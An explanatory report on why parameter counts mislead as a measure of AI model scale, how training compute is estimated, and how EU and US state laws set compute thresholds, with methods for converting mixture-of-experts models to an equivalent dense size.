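# Measuring the Scale of AI Models for Regulation When Parameter Counts Mislead

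## Why does a parameter count not compare one model with another?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. It gets its abilities from training on a very large body of writing. Developers usually state its size as a number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model that training sets. Lawmakers also refer to parameter counts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quote a recital of the EU's AI Act that treats models "with at least a billion of parameters" and a large amount of training data as able to do a wide range of tasks. A law that puts extra duties on the most powerful models needs a measure of scale, a single number for how large or powerful a model is, and it has to mean the same thing for every model the law covers. The parameter count has the advantage that a developer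 knows it before training begins, but models of different designs use their parameters differently.

Three models illustrate this. All are old by the standards of late 2026, but their developers published the figures that the arithmetic needs. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, roughly a short word or part of one. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 14.8 trillion training tokens. Gemma 3 27B has 27 billion parameters, and Google DeepMind trained it on 14 trillion tokens. As the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) explains, it learned to imitate the outputs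 of another model.

DeepSeek-V3 stores the most parameters of the three models, but Llama uses the most for each token, eleven times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Gemma stores and uses the fewest, yet it ranked first and Llama last when people voted on pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them.

### What a parameter count leaves out

A parameter count works well for comparing models that share a basic design, are trained in similar ways and have enough data that it does not hold them back. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained such models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on the same collection of web text. The error in the models' predictions fell smoothly as the count rose, by about 5% with each doubling. Varying the ratio of width to depth fortyfold had only a slight effect. Developers have since changed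 the design, the training and the amount of data, each in their own way.

Llama 3.1 405B has the older, dense design, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model, such as DeepSeek-V3, contains sub-networks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. Most layers of DeepSeek-V3 have 257 experts. A small router scores 256 of them against the incoming token, and the model runs the token through the few with the highest scores. The remaining expert processes every token, and the model adds up the results. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts 11.5 billion parameters in each of these layers, of which about 11.3 billion belong to experts, and most of those are not used for any given token.

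The router may send the next token to experts that were idle for this one, and DeepSeek adjusts the router throughout training so that the work spreads evenly across experts. Such a model therefore has two parameter counts, total and active. Neither is the size of the dense model that would perform as well, and finding that size is a separate problem. Meta considered the same design for Llama but chose a dense one to keep training as stable as possible.

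Distillation changes how much a developer can get out of each parameter. In ordinary training, a model learns from the token that actually came next in a text. In distillation, a second model, the teacher, supplies probabilities for many possible next tokens, and the student learns to match them. For Gemma 3, Google DeepMind sampled 256 candidates per token, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. The student's 27 billion parameters include none of the teacher's, and whether some of the teacher's size should count towards the student's is another open question. Models also don't divide neatly into distilled and undistilled. DeepSeek, for example, transferred reasoning skill from one of its R1 models into DeepSeek-V3 in the last stage of training.

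Parameters also differ in how much space they take up, which depends on numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each one. In the common 16-bit format, the parameters of Gemma 3 27B fill 54 gigabytes. Google DeepMind also offers a version with the same number of parameters, briefly retrained and rounded to 4 bits, that fills 14.1 gigabytes.

A model's parameter count depends on which parameters are included. Kaplan and colleagues left out embedding parameters, the table that turns each entry in the model's vocabulary into a list of numbers, because the curves came out cleaner without them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that the Chinchilla study, DeepMind's 2022 work on dividing a computing budget between model size and data, counted all parameters. The choice makes little difference for large models, but it changes the count by 30 per cent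 for the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, where embeddings make up 302 million of the total. Gemma 3 27B has 25.6 billion ordinary parameters, 1.4 billion for embeddings and 0.4 billion in a component that processes images.

Token counts are also hard to compare between models. Gemma's vocabulary has about 262,000 entries and DeepSeek-V3's has about 129,000, so the two models split the same page into different numbers of tokens. Gemma's 14 trillion training tokens also include images.

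### How parameters and tokens give training compute

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplications or additions, used to train a model. A simple rule from Kaplan and colleagues estimates it from the number of parameters and the number of tokens.

Training repeats two passes over all the data. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token. The computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, for a total of 2 FLOP per parameter.

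In the backward pass, the computer works out how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. For each parameter, it calculates how the error depends on the parameter itself, which determines the adjustment, and how the error depends on the parameter's input, which it uses to calculate the adjustments in the layer below. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition, so the backward pass takes 4 FLOP per parameter.

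Together the two passes cost 6 FLOP per parameter per token. With *N* parameters and *D* tokens, training compute *C* is therefore

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

The rule leaves out some of the compute used for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others in the passage. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) includes a formula for this extra compute, which grows with the length of the passage and makes up a larger share of the total in small models. It is minor for large models trained on passages of ordinary length. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues checked the rule on Llama 3.1 405B. The rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same figure Meta reports. This is about 6 per cent less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP given by a detailed calculation. The rule does not work for models that apply the same parameters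 many times to one input, as some image models do.

For a mixture-of-experts model, *N* has to be the number of active parameters, because an expert that does not run performs no operations. The three estimates are then:

- Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- DeepSeek-V3: 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Gemma 3 27B: 6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (14 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

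Putting DeepSeek-V3's total parameters into the formula gives 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eighteen times too much and well above Llama's total. DeepSeek's hardware figures rule that out. The company reports 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training, the main stage of training, on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 chip for the Chinese market with the same peak speed for this kind of arithmetic. To perform that many operations in that time, each chip would have had to average about 6 × 10¹⁵ per second. Erben and colleagues put the H100's theoretical peak at close to 10¹⁵ per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and 8-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek used for much of the work, roughly doubles it. The active parameter count implies an average of about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ per second, which is within the chips' peak speed.

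The estimate for Gemma covers only the student model's training. Training and running the teacher model took further operations, and counting rules differ on which of these a regulator should add.

### How the rankings conflict

The table sets the figures side by side, with each model's rank in brackets.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Dense | Mixture-of-experts | Dense, distilled |
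| Total parameters | 405 billion (2) | 671 billion (1) | 27 billion (3) |
| Active parameters | 405 billion (1) | 37 billion (2) | 27 billion (3) |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Training compute, FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ (1) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ (2) | 2.3 × 10²⁴ (3) |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 1269 (3) | 1318 (2) | 1338 (1) |

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The votes produce ratings like those of chess players. By the usual formula for such ratings, Gemma's 69-point lead over Llama means that voters would prefer its answer about 60 per cent of the time, and its 20-point lead over DeepSeek-V3 means about 53 per cent. All three ratings come from the Gemma report, and Gemma's was preliminary. The report's running text gives Llama's rating as 1257 instead of 1269, but this does not change the order of the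 three models.

So the ranking by training compute is the exact reverse of the ranking by voters' preference. But Gemma is not clearly the most capable of the three, because its benchmark results are mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across academic subjects, DeepSeek-V3 scored 75.9, Llama 73.3 and Gemma 67.5, which happens to match the order of their total parameters. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Gemma scored 89.0 and Llama 73.8. Each developer ran these tests under its own settings, which is why Google DeepMind declined to compare Gemma's results with those of other companies' models. The Arena tests all models under the same conditions, but it measures what people like in a chat, which may have little to do with the abilities that worry a regulator.

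### Four meanings of "scale"

The rankings conflict because "scale" can mean what a model stores, what it uses for each token, what its developer spent on training it, or what it can do.

The memory a model needs determines who can run a copy, and total parameters are a fair guide to that memory, provided the precision is known. Google DeepMind designed the Gemma 3 family for phones, laptops and high-end graphics chips. *Memory Analysis* puts DeepSeek-V3 at about 1,250 gigabytes in 16-bit form. That would fill more than a dozen data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

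The number of parameters a model uses for each token determines how much computation it takes to run. At 2 FLOP per active parameter, Llama needs about 810 billion operations to process a token, DeepSeek-V3 about 74 billion and Gemma about 54 billion. DeepSeek-V3 stores 25 times as many parameters as Gemma but needs only 1.4 times as many operations per token.

Training compute depends as much on the amount of data as on the size of the model. In the three-model example, the models rank in the same order by active parameters and by training compute only because the developers used similar numbers of tokens. The European Commission lists an unnamed model with 3.8 billion parameters that was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, using about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another model on its list has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, using 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly twice as much.

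Parameter count is an even poorer guide to training computation for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Trinity Large, one such model, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, according to *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data. Training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen3-8B, a dense model with 8 billion parameters, a fiftieth as many, took more computation to train because it used 36 trillion tokens and all of its parameters for each one. The same paper puts it at 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

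This is why the Commission chose training compute over parameter count as its main sign that a model is general-purpose. Compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of data in one figure that a developer can estimate fairly easily, so the Commission could set a single threshold instead of two. The Commission also calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

Laws on powerful AI are mostly about what a model can do, which can change while the other three stay the same. Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B come from the same developer, have about the same number of parameters and had similar amounts of training data, so their 6 × *N* × *D* estimates are also nearly the same. Yet between the two versions, the score on MMLU-Pro rose from 56.9 to 67.5, the score on MATH from 55.6 to 89.0, and the Arena rating from 1220 to 1338. Google DeepMind attributes much of the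 improvement to a new recipe for post-training, the shorter stage in which a developer tunes a finished base model to follow instructions and solve problems.

Newer models show the same pattern. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but achieves comparable results on several benchmarks. The chapter attributes the result to careful selection and cleaning of training data. A small model can still trail a large one on some tests while matching it on others.

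### Who still publishes parameter counts?

People outside the leading companies cannot rank the strongest models of 2026 by parameter count because most of the counts are not public. Stanford HAI, with data up to February 2026, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose no parameter counts for several of their most resource-intensive models. Published counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but estimates of training compute kept rising over the same period, so the plateau probably reflects limited disclosure more than the actual size of models.

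*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores 13 developers on what they make public. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI got no points for basic information about their models, a category that includes model size.

Outsiders can count the parameters only of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Trinity Large, which is typical of the current design, uses about 3 per cent of its parameters for each token, compared with 5.5 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. As that share falls, the total parameter count becomes a less reliable measure of the compute needed to run or train a model.

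Secrecy is a smaller obstacle for a regulator than for outside researchers, because a law can require a developer to disclose its figures in confidence. But secrecy makes it hard for anyone else to check whether a threshold covers the right models. Stanford HAI takes its compute figures from the research group Epoch AI, which estimates them from hardware and running time, or from the model's design and the amount of data. When Epoch AI lacks the information for either method, it can infer compute from benchmark results. Estimates made this way cannot be evidence that compute predicts capability, because they already assume it does.

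## What do current laws measure, and what must such a measure do?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all decide which AI models to regulate mainly by training compute. None uses parameter count as a threshold, although the EU includes it among several criteria for exceptional cases. The American laws add a test of the developer's revenue. The table lists each trigger (the measured condition that brings a model or its developer under a legal duty) and the main duties that follow.

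| Law | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | More than 10²³ FLOP, and able to generate language, or images or video from text | Keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, follow copyright law, publish a summary of the training content |
| EU, models with systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | All of the above; also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
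| California, New York, Illinois: frontier developers | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | Publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents |
| The same states: large frontier developers | The same, and annual revenue above $500 million | All of the above; also publish and follow a safety framework, and report to the state on risks from internal use |

### The EU's two thresholds

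The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to do a wide range of tasks. That definition contains no number, so the European Commission set a threshold of 10²³ FLOP in its guidelines, roughly the compute developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large data set. The Commission treats this figure only as an indication, so a model above it can fall outside the definition if it lacks generality, and one below it can still qualify. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

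Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and therefore counts as a model with systemic risk. *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act therefore uses training compute as a proxy for capability, and the recital describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations" at the time the Act came into force.

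The provider, the company that puts the model on the market, can try to rebut the presumption. *Article 52* gives it two weeks to notify the European Commission once the model passes the threshold, or once it becomes clear that the model will. With the notification, the provider can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute, for example because the most advanced models are now well ahead of it. The heavier duties apply in the meantime and end only if the Commission accepts the argument. Safeguards generally don't help the provider's case because, as the Commission explains, they reduce a systemic risk but the model still presents it.

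A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. The Commission's indicative threshold for this is a third of the original model's training compute. For DeepSeek-V3 that would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far more than most companies use to adapt a model.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information or access to a model, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn from the market, according to its notice *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Models on the market before August 2025, such as the three in the running example, have until August 2027 to comply.

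### Designation on other grounds

The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Prighter's copy of *Annex XIII* lists the number of parameters as the first criterion, followed by the quality or size of the training data, the training compute (or a substitute such as cost, time or energy) and the kinds of input and output. The European Commission also lists capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools.

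The annex assigns no weights to these criteria and does not specify whether the number of parameters is total or active. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion total parameters but only 37 billion active ones. This ambiguity may do little harm in an overall judgement based on many facts, but it would make a threshold with the same wording unworkable.

The Act obliges the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The Commission's guidance on the Act names no model designated on grounds other than compute, though such a model may exist. More detailed criteria may not come soon. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported on an internal document in which the Commission had de-prioritised the rules on designation.

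### California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois set their compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. New York and Illinois use nearly the same wording. A general-purpose model above the threshold is a "frontier model" by definition, so its developer cannot avoid the law by showing that the model is weak.

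Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties in California's law: publishing a safety framework, publishing a report before releasing a new model, sending the state assessments of catastrophic risk, and reporting critical safety incidents. The extent of a developer's duties depends on its revenue. The New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026) requires every frontier developer to publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. A large frontier developer, one whose revenue, including its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must add summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

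Every frontier developer in New York must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. But the attorney general can seek penalties only from large developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Large developers must also register with the state. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened, with a deadline of 1 January 2027.

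A developer's revenue shows whether it can afford the paperwork, but not how dangerous its models are. A well-funded new company with no revenue yet could train a model using far more than 10²⁶ operations and owe only the lighter duties.

New York's RAISE Act originally used cost instead of revenue, and law firms' summaries disagree about whether any cost test survived. The test for models required a frontier model to have cost more than $100 million in compute. The test for companies, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on compute for at least one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists the model test as part of the law, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute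 Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version follows California's definition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that revenue has replaced the company test.

The statute no longer contains either cost test. *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) (S8828 in the Senate and A9449 in the Assembly) repeals the old article and replaces it. The definitions set for January, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), include the 10²⁶ threshold and the $500 million revenue line but omit compute cost and an earlier clause on distilled models.

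The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds outside audits, requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The audit covers the developer's framework and published reports. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. A developer that wrongly puts its model below 10²⁶ operations never has to hire an auditor, so the audits are unlikely to catch that mistake.

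### Two kinds of error

All three example models took more than 10²³ FLOP to train, but only Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵, exceeds the EU's threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3 reaches a third of that threshold and Gemma 3 27B less than a quarter. None reaches the American threshold. The EU therefore presumes systemic risk only for Llama, although voters preferred both other models and DeepSeek-V3 also beat it on MMLU-Pro.

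A threshold can fail by missing a dangerous model or by covering a harmless one. In the second case, the developer pays for tests, documents and staff, and may release the model later than planned. A small company might give up the project. But these burdens are limited, and the company that bears them knows about them and has a strong incentive to object. In the EU, the Commission can lift the duties if the company persuades it that they should not apply.

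When the threshold misses a dangerous model, the harm falls mostly on other people. New York and Illinois define a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. A later ruling cannot undo harm of that kind. The error is also harder to notice, because a developer below the threshold has no duty to report incidents, so the regulator may first hear of the model after the harm has happened.

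A simple calculation shows how much this difference matters. Let *p* be the probability that a model would cause a disaster if its developer had no special duties, *M* the cost of the disaster, *e* the chance that the duties would prevent it, and *H* the cost of the duties. Imposing them is worthwhile when

*p* × *e* × *M* > *H*, or equivalently *p* > *H* / (*e* × *M*)

Suppose the duties cost $10 million per model, a disaster would cost $1 billion, and the duties would prevent half of all disasters. A regulator would then be right to cover any model for which *p* exceeds 2 per cent, including one that is 97 per cent likely to be harmless. These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on *e*. If the duties prevented only one disaster in a hundred, they would not be worth imposing even on a model certain to cause one.

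The calculation supports low thresholds for light duties and higher thresholds for more burdensome ones, which is roughly how the EU has arranged its two tiers. But it leaves out the regulator's limited time. Every harmless model the law covers takes time that the regulator could spend on a dangerous one, so a very low threshold can make the duties less effective.

California's lawmakers knowingly accepted that their law could miss some risky models. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation. The EU can deal with such a model by designating it, but New York's regulator cannot add a model that falls below the threshold.

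### Eight requirements for the measure

If a measure ranks models in the wrong order, lowering the threshold brings in more harmless models and may still leave out a dangerous one. A measure has to meet eight requirements to be regulatory-grade, meaning good enough to carry legal consequences. One comes from *Recital 111*, which says that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. The others follow from what developers, regulators and auditors are expected to do with the number under these laws.

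1. The law can define it clearly. Two people who read the definition should count the same things. Drafting slips are easy to make: New York's amending act penalises anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without registering, but it defines only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". A reader can guess what that phrase means. Nobody can guess whether "the number of parameters" means total or active parameters.

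2. The developer can know it before release. Developers must publish their reports no later than the day they release a model, and some dangers arise earlier. New York's frameworks have to cover the theft of unreleased models and the risks of using a model inside the company. The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate compute before a large pre-training run begins, and New York's definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who "intends to use" enough of it. Capability is harder to know in advance. *Recital 111* accepts that people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better once it is on the market.

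3. A second party can reproduce it. Someone else with the same information should get the same answer, or at least one within a known margin. The Commission lets providers choose how to estimate their compute, and methods differ. The 6 per cent gap between the two estimates for Llama 3.1 405B makes no difference so far above the threshold. But if the same gap applied to a model that came out at 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6 × *N* × *D* rule, a detailed calculation would give about 1.03 × 10²⁵, and the choice of method would decide whether the EU presumed systemic risk.

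4. An outsider can check it without full access. A model's parameters and training data are valuable secrets, and every additional copy is another one to steal. New York lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. The Commission can demand access to a model, but it first needs some reason to look. Indirect evidence is useful here. DeepSeek's reported chip-hours, for example, were enough to rule out the higher compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 without a look at the training code.

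5. It is comparable across designs. Two models with the same reading should be about equally capable, whether they are dense, mixture-of-experts or distilled. Otherwise the law treats similar models differently because of how their developers built them. Parameter counts fail this requirement, and the example of Llama and DeepSeek-V3 raises doubts about training compute too.

6. It is stable over time. The reading for an unchanged model should not move because other models have come out or because someone has revised a test. Llama's training compute is the same now as it was in July 2024. The threshold itself may still have to move, since the EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission has a duty to update the figure when necessary. An update of that kind is a public decision, with a date. If the unit drifted, the law would cover different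 models without anyone having decided that it should.

7. It is hard to manipulate. A developer should not be able to lower the reading without also making the model less capable. The Commission closes off one trick by treating all versions that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, so a new product name does not restart the count.

8. It is open to challenge. A developer needs to see how the regulator arrived at the number and to have a way of disputing it. In the EU, a provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. After a designation, it can ask for a reassessment once six months have passed, if it has new reasons. In New York a developer can dispute the count but cannot argue that a model above 10²⁶ operations is harmless. Challenges also need to work in the other direction, for models that the measure has missed. The EU's scientific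 panel can raise an alert about such a model, but the decision to designate it rests with the Commission.

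## Can a mixture-of-experts model be given an equivalent dense size?

The equivalent dense size of a mixture-of-experts model is the number of parameters a dense model would need to perform as well after training on the same data. Researchers usually judge performance by loss, the average error in predicting the next token. Several conversion methods exist, but their results differ widely. For DeepSeek-V3, which stores 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token, the usable methods give estimates from about 53 billion to about 440 billion.

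### Why neither count predicts performance

In each mixture-of-experts layer, the router picks the *k* experts with the highest scores for the token. It also converts those scores into weights, which determine how much each expert's result counts when the layer adds the results up. Sebastian Raschka, who writes explanations of language-model design, gives this simplified formula:

output = Σ *g*ᵢ(*x*) × *E*ᵢ(*x*), summed over the *k* chosen experts

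Here *x* is the list of numbers that represents the token, *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the result from expert *i*, and *g*ᵢ(*x*) is the weight given to that result. In DeepSeek-V3, *k* is 8, not counting the expert that always runs. The next layer has its own router and experts, so two tokens in the same sentence can take different paths through the model.

The active count leaves out what the idle experts have learned, although the next token may need it. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) held the computation per token constant and varied the number of experts from 2 to 256. Loss fell as the number of experts increased, so models with the same active count can perform very differently.

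The total parameter count overstates the equivalent dense size. Only a small part of the model is used for any one token, and each expert is trained only on the tokens routed to it. If the router spreads the work evenly, each of DeepSeek-V3's 256 routed experts trained on a thirty-second of the 14.8 trillion training tokens, or about 460 billion. In a dense model with the same 671 billion parameters, every parameter would have trained on all 14.8 trillion.

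Epoch AI notes that a mixture-of-experts model is also cheaper to run than a dense model with the same total parameter count, but more expensive than one with the same active count.

### The effective parameter count

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, made an early attempt at a conversion. They trained 168 models, some dense and others with up to 512 experts, and fitted this formula to the results:

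log *L* = *a* log *N* + *b* log *Ê* + *c* log *N* × log *Ê* + *d*

*L* is the loss and *N* the number of active parameters. *Ê* is the number of experts, adjusted because the benefit levels off when there are very many. The term with *c* allows the benefit of extra experts to depend on the size of the model. Clark and colleagues then worked out which dense model would have the same loss and called its size the effective parameter count. Their solution can be rearranged as

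effective parameter count = *N* × (*Ê* / *E*₀)^*r*, where *r* = (*b* + *c* log *N*) / (*a* + *c* log *E*₀)

*E*₀ is the value of *Ê* for a single expert. For the best of the three routing techniques tested, *a* is −0.082, *b* is −0.108, *c* is 0.009 and *E*₀ is 1.85, with logarithms to base 10. With these values, *r* shrinks as the model grows. With 128 experts, a model with 5 million active parameters would match a dense model with about 52 million, a tenfold gain. A model with 37 billion active parameters would match a dense model with about 70 billion, less than double, and the gain disappears at 937 billion active parameters.

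Most of these models used one expert at a time, so applying the formula to DeepSeek-V3 takes some judgement. DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of its 256 experts at a time, which is like using 1 of 32, but its total parameter count is only 18 times its active parameter count because the experts share the rest of the model. Setting the number of experts to 18 in the formula gives an effective parameter count of 53 billion, and setting it to 32 gives 58 billion.

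Both figures are now mainly of historical interest. Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of what DeepSeek used, and warned that their values hold only for that amount of data. They recommended routing for models with up to 1.3 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek-V3 has 28 times that number.

### The geometric mean

A simpler rule takes the geometric mean of the two counts:

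equivalent dense size = √(total × active)

For DeepSeek-V3, the geometric mean of total and active parameters is √(671 × 37), or about 158 billion. This rule for estimating dense size seems to be folklore among people who run open-weight models, and online calculators still use it. Neither Clark and colleagues nor the main scaling-law papers of 2025 derive it.

It belongs, however, to a family of formulas that makes the methods easier to compare:

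equivalent dense size = active × (total / active)^*w*

The exponent *w* sets how much a model's idle parameters count towards its equivalent dense size, from not at all at 0 to fully at 1. The geometric mean sets *w* at one half for every model. Clark and colleagues' formula has nearly the same form, but its exponent is close to one half only for models with about 40 million active parameters.

The geometric mean of total and active parameters estimates equivalent dense size well for one pair of models and badly for another. Tian and colleagues report that DeepSeekMoE, an earlier DeepSeek model with 16 billion total and 2.8 billion active parameters, performs about as well as a dense model with 7 billion, close to the geometric mean of 6.7 billion. They also trained two models on the same trillion tokens. Ling-mini-beta, with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, reached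 a loss within about 0.01 of a 6.1-billion-parameter dense model's. Its geometric mean is 3.9 billion, more than a third too low.

### Scaling laws that include the amount of data

Newer studies let the amount of training data vary, which Clark and colleagues did not. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, trained more than 280 models with up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters, on up to 80 billion tokens. In their formula, one part of the loss falls as the model grows and another falls as the data *D* grows, and the number of experts affects both:

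*L* = *a* *Ê*^*δ* *N*^(*α* + *γ* ln *Ê*) + *b* *Ê*^*ω* *D*^(*β* + *ζ* ln *Ê*) + *c*

The formula looks forbidding, but for a fixed number of experts it becomes quite simple. With the fitted values, rounded:

- Dense model: *L* = 30.4 / *N*^0.182 + 54.0 / *D*^0.197 + 1.36
- 32 experts: *L* = 16.5 / *N*^0.156 + 235 / *D*^0.265 + 1.36

Putting DeepSeek-V3's active parameters and training tokens into the second line gives a loss of about 1.81. According to the first line, a dense model trained on the same tokens would need about 90 billion parameters to reach that loss, or about 79 billion if the calculation uses 18 experts instead of 32.

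This figure is probably too low. Ludziejewski and colleagues tested models that use one full-sized expert per token, whereas DeepSeek-V3 uses several small ones, which they expect to work better. The calculation also goes far beyond their experiments. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter, and they describe a ratio of about 414 as outside the range of their data.

Tian and colleagues got a much higher result by measuring something slightly different. Their "efficiency leverage" is the compute needed to train a dense model to a given loss, divided by the compute that a mixture-of-experts model needs to get there. If both models train on the same number of tokens, this is also the ratio of the dense model's size to the active count. They trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and arrived at

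leverage = (*A* + 0.016)^*q*, where *q* = 1.23 − 0.076 log *C* − 0.117 log *G* + 0.017 (log *G*)²

*A* is the share of experts that run for each token, *C* is the compute, and *G* is granularity, which is higher when the experts are smaller. The paper does not specify the bases of the formula's logarithms, but base 10 for *C* and base 2 for *G* reproduce its prediction of sevenfold leverage for a model like Ling-mini-beta.

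For DeepSeek-V3, *A* is 9/257, or 3.5 per cent, and *G* is 7. The leverage is then between 10.6 and 11.8, depending on whether *C* covers only the forward pass, as in the paper's definition, or all of training. Multiplying the model's 37 billion active parameters by this leverage gives an equivalent dense size of about 390 to 440 billion parameters. The main experiments behind the formula used at most 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and training DeepSeek-V3 took about ten thousand times as much.

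The two results furthest apart are Clark's, in which the advantage of routing shrinks as models grow, and Tian's, in which it increases with compute. Tian and colleagues attribute the difference to the fixed data set in Clark's study. For a given amount of compute, a mixture-of-experts model does best with fewer active parameters and more tokens than a dense one, so training every model on the same 130 billion tokens held back the large mixture-of-experts models most. This is a convincing reason to distrust the old figure of 53 to 58 billion, but it doesn't show that the new trend continues for another four orders of magnitude.

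Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, provide an example of how such a formula can break down. They used between 3 × 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOP per model and fitted

*L* = *a* / *N*^*α* + *b* / *D*^*β* + *c* / (1 − *S*)^*λ* + *d* / ((1 − *S*)^*δ* *N*^*γ*) + *e*

In this formula, *N* is the total parameter count and *S*, for sparsity, is the share of experts that stay idle. The formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the data used to fit it, but only 68 per cent in models with a sparsity of 98 per cent, which were held back as a test. For DeepSeek-V3 it gives an equivalent dense size of about 1.9 trillion parameters, nearly three times the model's actual total. At DeepSeek-V3's sparsity, the formula implies that switching off most of the experts would improve any model with more than about 200 billion parameters, with no change in the training data. That is hardly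 believable, so the 1.9 trillion figure is useless as a conversion, even though the formula may work well at the sizes tested.

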